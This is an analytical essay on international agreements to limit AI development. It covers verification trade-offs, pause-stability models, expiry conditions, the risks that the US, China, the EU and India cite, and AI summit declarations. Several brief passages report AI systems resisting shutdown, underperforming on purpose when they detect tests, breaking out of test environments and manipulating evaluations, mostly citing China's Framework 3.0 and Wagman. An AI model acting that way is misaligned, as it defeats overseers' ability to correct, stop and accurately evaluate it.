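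The second requirement wouldn't matter if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman showed that the two states could then always make a deal, however tempting cheating was and however hostile their aims. With perfect monitoring, a state that caught its rival arming could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. On this account, rivals don't need to trust each other or want the same things. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

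States can sometimes avoid the problem by relying on their own spies and satellites, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships this way, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, since a factory could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections, partly because its admirals feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

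By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to know, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of why he resisted.

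Negotiators can reduce the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. Its negotiators devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

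Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differed in period and weapons, and the arms races in those cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is decent evidence that the problem is common, though the cases also involved other obstacles, such as domestic politics.

AI looks like a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's standards. The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden system, and inspecting them could expose valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists algorithms, users' data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy) among these secrets. It adds that locating a data centre reveals little about what its owner does with it. To reduce the exposure, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from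 sensitive military sites. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, if both sides can find one they trust.

A government's reason for joining an agreement also affects how it views inspectors. Under the imagined ban on self-copying, the government that feared loss of control might welcome foreign engineers in every data centre, while the one that feared theft might see them as the threat it had joined to prevent.

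### Why a pause may get harder to keep

Coe and Vaynman left out the cost of inspections, which they thought trivial compared with the cost of arms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the cost of monitoring but leaves out the danger of exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman had included. It models two countries that agree to pause development of the most advanced AI while continuing safety research.

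In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to pick up, so it would need twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped. That gives the leader up to a year to discover a secret project and restart its own.

But countries can keep building data centres during the pause, which stops only research. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The time to respond would then have halved, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

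In this section's notation, Gan's example has T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both countries. These payoffs come from assumed values for survival and strategic control, assumed development costs, and a risk of catastrophe of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country that cheats gets P if it is caught in time and T if it isn't. Complying is therefore the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 32%. This is the same fraction as before, but it now applies to the chance of detection instead of patience.

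Inspectors have to work faster to achieve that 32% in less time, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than it gains from avoiding the race. In the example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting would bring the date forward to month 10.9. If the countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research, and could verify it, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

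In this model, an agreement is harder for countries that are evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original price of monitoring.

Gan gave the two countries the same payoffs, but the formulas also show what happens if their beliefs differ. Suppose the follower makes a fairly modest change to its estimate of the risk that a race would end in catastrophe, lowering it from 40% to 30%. Its P rises from 1.0 to 1.3, so it gains less from the agreement and will pay less for monitoring. The countries then need 10.3 months to respond, and the agreement becomes unworkable just before month six, about a year earlier than it would have at 40%.

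These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model also treats overtaking the leader during the pause as decisive, but in Gan's simulation a follower that secretly overtakes during a three-year pause still loses the overall race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first. The clock therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it applies to any pause that leaves countries free to accumulate chips.

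### Agreeing on when a limit should end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considered a different weakness, that parties may agree on a limit but not on when to lift it. The analysis is qualitative rather than mathematical. Finke supposes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Some less capable states stay outside the agreement, and no member can switch off another's data centres. Members comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations.

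A good condition for relaxing the cap would be met only once the danger had passed. But Finke points out that the parties can't write such a condition unless they agree on the danger as well as the cap. One government may want protection from AI systems that escape control, another from engineered pandemics, and a third from mass unemployment. If researchers solved the first problem, the first government would want to raise the cap, but the third would see no reason to.

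Finke reviewed treaties on arms, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none defined a point at which it would have succeeded and could end. They mostly set out how a state can leave before the treaty's purpose is met. This omission may matter more for limits on a technology that most governments want to use than for a ban on biological weapons, which few want lifted.

Each possible condition has a drawback. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and developers can spend the time before it preparing to race once it passes. A few years without accidents would be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful systems that nobody had yet built. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the most accurate test, but experts disagree about how much would be enough.

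Finke therefore recommends leaving the question open at first. The cap would take effect at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based the notice period on how quickly an outsider could build a large data centre, since the fastest so far took about four months.

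This would be an incompletely theorized agreement whose parties have to agree on its justification by a set date. It gives them time to gather evidence, and Finke expects beliefs about risk to converge as the risks become clearer. But an extension needs everyone's consent, so a government that has stopped worrying has the stronger position in year five. If the cap continued by default, governments that were still worried would have the stronger position, though fewer governments might then sign.

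### Whether demanding limits need a shared fear

The most demanding proposal is to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. Members would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, put any cluster of more than sixteen top-end chips in a monitored facility, and restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence. The halt might last for decades.

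Scher and his co-authors admitted that American and Chinese leaders weren't worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They thought the political will would come if leaders understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. The worked example shows why a halt might depend on such a belief. Suppose that giving up many of AI's benefits lowers R from 3 to 2 for both states. A still complies when its threshold rises to 0.5, but B's threshold rises to 0.75 and it stops complying. B would comply only if its P fell from 1 to 0, meaning that it came to think a race as bad as A does.

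But B could think so for a different reason than A does. Scher and colleagues noted that governments might support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or instability between the great powers, even if they weren't worried about AI escaping control. Their draft also relies on benefits for members and pressure on outsiders. Governments that joined for different reasons face a harder problem later, when they have to decide whether to lift the halt, or whether to use force against someone who breaks it.

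Several models support the claim that enough fear can put restraint in a state's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than win as long as the other holds back too (R is larger than T). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes the same way and concludes that cooperation is realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks. In these models, a state still needs to be confident that its rival sees the danger, but once it is, it has no reason to cheat.

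Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar result for two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, even without a treaty. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder if companies can hide their newest systems for a time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

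But one side's fear can be a weakness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they are less afraid and nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

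Gan found a related problem when the two countries accept the model's own, much higher estimate that a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader discovered a secret project, it would rather let its rival get ahead than restart such a race. The follower can foresee this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. More fear of a race therefore helps an agreement if it makes each state unwilling to race alone, but not if it only makes each unwilling to respond when the other cheats.

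Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a less demanding agreement, based on warning signs that the two countries would choose in advance. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, doubts that they will soon agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, or about a permanent limit on the speed of development. The warning signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests, or sharp progress towards dangerous biological abilities. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Verification would only have to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

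The models support that last point, since a 32% chance of detection was enough in Gan's example. Countries would also give up less by acting on warning signs than by halting, because they could keep most of the benefits of AI until the restrictions took effect. That raises R, so a government could accept the rule even if it feared racing less. Wagman's proposal doesn't require trust or shared values, but it does require a shared fear. "They need agreement on catastrophe," Wagman writes, and the argument rests on the assumption that neither government would gain from losing control of such systems.

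Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) had earlier proposed something between a halt and Wagman's brakes in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would not have to decide beforehand that all such systems were too dangerous, but they would have to accept the auditors' judgement.

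Both plans depend on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues reported that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a system's score, and that a system that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A government that does not want to pause could usually find a reason to doubt a positive result. The parties could reduce these disputes by agreeing in advance on the tests and the score that triggers a pause, though AI systems might learn to recognise the tests or developers might train them to pass.

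The brakes would also come on just when a country was close to a powerful new capability and had the most to gain from continuing, so T would be at its highest. The leader would probably reach the warning signs first. If only the leader had to stop, its rival could use the pause to catch up, and a leader that foresaw this might never sign. A rule that stopped both countries as soon as either reached the threshold would be easier for the leader to accept. But the leader would then have to report its progress honestly, and its rival would have to stop because of a danger that existed only in the leader's laboratories.

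## What governments say they fear from AI

Outsiders mostly have to learn what governments want from limits on AI by reading what those governments publish. American and Chinese officials now write about many of the same dangers, but they rank them differently and sometimes want the same safeguard for different reasons.

### The United States

*America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, is the fullest statement of the Trump administration's AI policy. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the White House presented winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy, and Trump wrote that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". Most of the plan's recommendations would help American companies build AI faster, and the fear behind them is that China will get ahead.

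Dangers from AI itself take up much less of the plan. It calls for officials to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also recommends research on how to understand and control AI models. Nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on one in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. A government with that worry would presumably also object to a system that escaped human control altogether, but the plan does not discuss that possibility.

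Two directives from June 2026 are more cautious, as Klare (2026) argues in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The first, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The second, a memorandum on AI in national security, requires the systems used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Both the plan and the memorandum therefore support control on the ground that soldiers and intelligence officers need reliable tools.

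The history of the executive order also shows disagreement within the administration. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he thought it might weaken America's technological lead. In an earlier draft, officials had requested 90 days of access to look for dangers, three times as long as Trump would accept, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

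The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a presidential action of 29 September 2026, is weaker evidence of fear than its title suggests. It made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, so depending on the legal definition, an American promise to control super intelligence might cover every chatbot or hardly anything. The same day, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

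### China

In September 2025, China's computer emergency centre and TC260, the committee that writes many of the country's AI standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It covers nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters worried that AI would reduce the demand for labour and that terrorists could use it to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They put loss of control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. They wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers to install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

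The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer point out that China has so far used binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, so a risk's place in a standards document is a poor guide to its priority for the government.

A year later, the committee replaced it with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The new framework cites reports of models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, did badly on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people should watch whether its progress outruns human foresight and control, but it still calls innovation the first priority.

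Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 carries more authority but is less detailed. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. One of his four proposals was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable.

The strongest language appeared in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay also describes automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and the danger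 that an algorithm's error could escalate a war while commanders have less time to think. The journal's website repeated the passage on survival eleven days later, in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its editors evidently stood by it.

People disagree about how much this one essay reveals about policy. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing AI down. The meaning of its key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

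These Chinese texts are also not independent of each other. Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay share an identical passage about preventing misuse and keeping AI always under human control, and both repeat Xi's remark that AI innovation has entered an unprecedentedly active period. The repetition shows which sentences officials can safely write, but not that regulators and Party theorists separately reached the same conclusion.

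There are signs of disagreement too. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China had dismissed American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering" in September. She argued that Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart. But two months later, a Party journal discussed human survival. Chinese companies may also not share the regulators' caution about self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

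None of these documents says outright that AI could weaken the Party's hold on power. Outsiders infer that fear from the censorship rules and the Party's general habits. Sheehan and Singer argue that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving Party control. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the official concern about control would remain if the Party felt secure.

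### The European Union and India

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, while encouraging the use of AI. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and does not cover military systems. A voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable models addresses other dangers. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, based a sample company policy mainly on the code. The policy's four main categories of risk are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. During negotiations over the Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most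 capable models.

India's electronics and IT ministry made "Innovation over Restraint" one of the seven principles in its *AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025. The ministry listed loss of control among the risks, but gave more attention to harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, especially against vulnerable groups. In March 2024, it had told companies to get government permission before releasing untested AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later.

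The table sorts the reasons by government and cites a document for each. "Stated" means that officials put the concern in writing, and "inferred" means that the reader has to supply part of it.

| Reason for limits | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inferred from the Action Plan: models are hard to predict and explain | Stated by Qing Yuan: a possible threat to human survival | Stated in the Code of Practice | Stated briefly in the Guidelines |
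| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Stated in the Action Plan: cyberattacks and weapons | Stated in Framework 2.0: weapons knowledge for terrorists | Stated in the Code of Practice: cyberattacks and weapons | Stated in the Guidelines: deepfakes and other malicious uses |
| Military accident | Inferred from the Action Plan: unpredictable models in defence | Stated by Qing Yuan: escalation after an algorithm's error | Outside the scope of the AI Act | Not a theme of the Guidelines |
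| Regime or party security | Not stated; the Action Plan does mention Chinese propaganda in AI models | Inferred from TC260's concern about illegal content | Stated in the AI Act as protection of democracy | Inferred from the Guidelines' concern for national security |
| Economic lead | Stated in the Action Plan as a main aim | Stated by TC260: innovation first, and fear of losing access to chips | Stated in the AI Act as support for innovation | Stated in the Guidelines: innovation over restraint |
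| Rights | Stated in the Action Plan: mainly free speech | Stated by TC260: the public's lawful rights | Stated in the AI Act as a main aim | Stated in the Guidelines: fairness |

The four governments come closest to agreeing on the risk of misuse. The fear of falling behind economically is an odd item on the list, because it is usually a reason to avoid limits on AI. A government with this fear will want limits only if they bind its rivals at least as tightly.

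### Anquan and "controllable"

Some of the apparent agreement depends on translation. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", which in English usually suggests accidents, and "security", which suggests enemies. The word appears in TC260's name, which is officially translated with "cybersecurity", and in the title of its framework, which is translated with "AI Safety". The official English version of Xi's question about algorithms in decision making presents it as a question about "security".

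Framework 3.0 uses the word *anquan* (safety or security) broadly. It lists "supply chain *anquan*" among the risks of AI and blames certain countries for using export controls to cut off chips and software. An American official would call that a trade or national security dispute and would not expect it in talks about AI safety. A Chinese official who raised it there would not necessarily be changing the subject, because the framework's classification of AI risks includes both supply chains and models that invent facts.

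English-speaking governments have also blurred the line between safety and security. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, so an agreement to cooperate on AI *anquan* could mean joint tests for runaway systems, protection against hackers or an end to chip controls. Each government could truthfully tell its public that the agreement was the kind it wanted.

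"Controllable" (*kekong*) is harder to interpret because it doesn't identify who is in control. When TC260's drafters discuss models that resist shutdown, they mean control by the operator. They also propose a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for trying out new products, where regulators keep the risks within bounds. Elsewhere they want AI to remain under human control, which could mean control by humanity as a whole. In Chinese industrial policy, "independent and controllable" describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

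An AI system can be controllable in one of these senses but not another. If a man downloads a model that does whatever he asks and runs it on his own computer, he controls it completely, but his government may not know it exists. A government might also be able to switch off any model in the country while the engineers who run them cannot predict how the models will behave. The American memorandum's "steerable, controllable" seems to concern the people who use a military system, whereas Xi's "safe and controllable" doesn't specify who should have control. Negotiators who want a concrete agreement should specify who must be able to stop which system, and how quickly, before they argue about why.

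### Studies that compare the two countries

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the US and China in their original languages. They coded the documents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and looked for overlap in the risks each country recognised and in its approach to governing them. They rated the overlap strong or moderate on several points, including the need for transparent algorithms and reliable systems, the value of involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety. The obstacles they identified came from strategic competition, as both countries invest heavily in their own AI and try to control the inputs the other needs.

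This is useful for choosing a topic for talks, but coding by topic records only whether two texts mention the same risk, not why they mention it. An American company may favour transparency so that customers trust its product, while a Chinese regulator may favour it because officials want to know how an algorithm recommends news. Their documents would both count towards the overlap. The result fits Sunstein's idea fairly well, but nearly everyone wants software to be reliable, and agreeing on that is much easier than agreeing on a red line. The study appeared in May 2025, before the Action Plan and Framework 2.0.

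An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in the United States and China, along with joint statements from summits and track-two dialogues. It found people in both countries who worried about AI systems escaping control, but a collection of quotations cannot show how common that worry is or whether anyone with power shares it.

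Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked where rivals could work together without harming themselves. They judged four areas of safety research against four risks: joint research might speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, leak sensitive information or give the rival an opening for sabotage. Verification methods and shared protocols looked the most suitable. Evaluations looked harder to cooperate on, because tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may involve national security secrets.

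The two governments most clearly share a fear of misuse by terrorists, but that fear is an awkward starting point for cooperation because joint tests for such misuse could reveal a good deal about weapons. Verification research requires less agreement about danger, since a government can help design a way to check a rule before deciding whether it wants the rule. These findings are expert judgements, however, and an official who distrusts the other side could score the same areas quite differently.

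### Whether the reasons are converging

If governments are coming to fear the same things, an agreement between them would rest on more shared reasoning than Sunstein's model suggests, and might last longer. The Chinese documents offer some evidence that their fears are converging. The first framework, from 2024, mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control only as an extreme scenario, and read more like a declaration of goals, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. By 2026 the drafters were describing specific incidents of models resisting shutdown. American policy also became more cautious in June 2026, at least on Klare's reading. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, one contributor reports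 seeing experts on both sides voice similar concerns about where AI is heading.

The American and Chinese governments have converged more on a list of dangers than on what to do about them or why. American officials justify control mostly by citing national security, and Chinese officials by citing social stability and, lately, the survival of humanity. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Both governments put AI development first, which gives them a reason to keep limits few.

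Convergence in governments' reasons can also reverse. In 2023 the United States, under President Joe Biden, joined China and other countries in a summit declaration that named "unintended issues of control" as a source of risk. Less than two years later, the Action Plan had a different emphasis because Americans had elected a different president.

Qing Yuan doubts that shared concern is enough. He says Western governments start from individual rights, while developing countries weigh those rights against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. As a result, they draw different red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, even though everyone accepts that AI should serve people. In Sunstein's terms, they agree on the abstract principle but not on the particulars, the reverse of what he observed among judges. Qing Yuan's remedy is still close to Sunstein's.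 He would build trust by starting with practical work on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. Nobody knows whether cooperation on flood warnings would make it easier to agree on weapons, and the argument also suits governments that want to postpone the harder subjects.

### The limits of official texts

Officials write for an audience, and stating a fear can be useful to their government. Tsinghua CISS argues that the United States talks about existential risk from frontier models because this makes American companies indispensable, that Europe talks about ethics because it is good at regulation, and that China calls AI safety a global public good in order to challenge Western dominance. The claim about the United States fits American laboratories better than the Action Plan, and a Chinese institute also has its own audience. But the general suspicion is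 fair, because a Chinese official who believed that AI might destroy humanity could write the same sentence as one who only wanted American laboratories to slow down.

A warning is somewhat harder to dismiss as diplomacy when a government gives it to its own officials. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, even though it came with an official English translation. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings soon afterwards, and the previous version had already led to Chinese technical standards. The *Qiushi* essay also deserves some weight as a message to Party members, though its complaints about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries were probably meant for foreigners too.

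Governments will rarely state some motives in official texts. No government is likely to announce that it wants a pause because it is behind, or that it would break a rule once it got ahead. Documents also reveal little about how a government would choose between two of its fears. Framework 2.0 warns that criminals could use openly released models to train malicious ones, but China has generally supported such releases, which help its companies win users abroad. A red line against releasing models that could help build weapons would force Chinese leaders to choose between preventing misuse and helping those companies, and the framework does not indicate which they would give up.

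## What states agreed to in AI summit declarations

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced at least one declaration, none of them legally binding. A joint declaration is better evidence of agreement than separate national policy papers that mention the same danger, because its signatories had to accept the same wording.

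### The four summits

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure to control them.

The United States and China both signed that sentence, which was notable, but the promises that follow it are weak. The signatories resolved to cooperate, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. Each would make its own policies on risk, which could differ with "national circumstances", and they would act on the risks only "as appropriate". A government could keep these promises without stopping anyone from building an AI system. In Sunstein's terms this is an abstract agreement, since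 the parties accepted that AI should be safe and left each government to decide what that required.

Governments signed two texts at the Seoul summit of May 2024, and both appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short, general declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, the most specific text of the series. The ministers recognised that an AI system could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by replicating itself without explicit human approval.

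This is close to the imagined ban on self-copying, but it doesn't ban anything. The ministers named the capability as a possible danger and postponed deciding when it would become too dangerous. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The British government described this more boldly in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK Government), announcing that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds".

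The ministers' statement is a mid-level agreement, because it names particular capabilities but leaves open why they are worrying and at what level to act. Chinese officials took part in the discussions in Seoul, but China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, so a country's absence from the list of signatories doesn't prove that it objected to the text.

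At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts moved the emphasis from safety to the benefits of AI. The summit's statement deals mostly with access to the technology, jobs, energy use, market concentration and international cooperation. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, including China and India but not the United States or Britain. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a higher total of 64.

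On safety, the Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Its clearest commitment was to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which UN members had already promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

A year later, the United States and China again signed the same text. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including Russia and Britain, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) counted 88 and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia) counted 91, presumably because some governments signed late.

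The endorsers mostly "recognize" or "take note of" things. For example, they took note of a charter on access to AI and recognized a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, while "risk" and "safety" don't occur at all. "Risk" occurs more than a dozen times in the Bletchley declaration. This is a very weak form of abstract agreement, since taking note of a charter doesn't imply agreeing with it.

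| Text | Signatories | What they undertook to do | Main form of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperate, support safety research and keep talking | Abstract |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Support AI safety institutes and links between them | Abstract |
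| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Work on proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Mid-level |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 countries and two organisations on Canada's list, including China but not the US | Help start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | Abstract |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations on the Indian embassy's list, including the US and China | Nothing specific | Abstract |

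The United States and China both signed only at Bletchley and New Delhi, where neither declaration committed them to anything difficult. China did not sign the one statement that named dangerous capabilities. Four summits are too few to prove that wider support requires vaguer wording, especially since the hosts had different goals. Britain called its summit to discuss safety, while India wanted more countries to benefit from AI.

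The summits produced some concrete agreement of the kind that interested Sunstein, but it concerned meetings, reports and institutions. For example, governments that disagreed about which risks to worry about could still agree to have scientists write a report.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, described the British and American refusals to sign its statement in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Britain complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many people also suspected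 that the Trump administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

Britain and the United States reached the same decision for different reasons, as Sunstein's judges do. But a refusal is much easier to agree on than a rule, because each government can refuse by itself and neither has to do anything afterwards. The French hosts also could learn little from the two governments' reasons about how to fix the text. Clearer rules on governance might have satisfied Britain, but they would probably have made the statement even less attractive to Vance. Cutting the passages on inclusion might have pleased the Americans without answering the British complaint.

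According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published statement mentions the UN several times and has a passage on AI and the environment, but it doesn't mention existential risk. If the report is correct, the United States got one of the three omissions it wanted and still refused to sign. The French may have wanted to leave out existential risk anyway, since speakers had dismissed it as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

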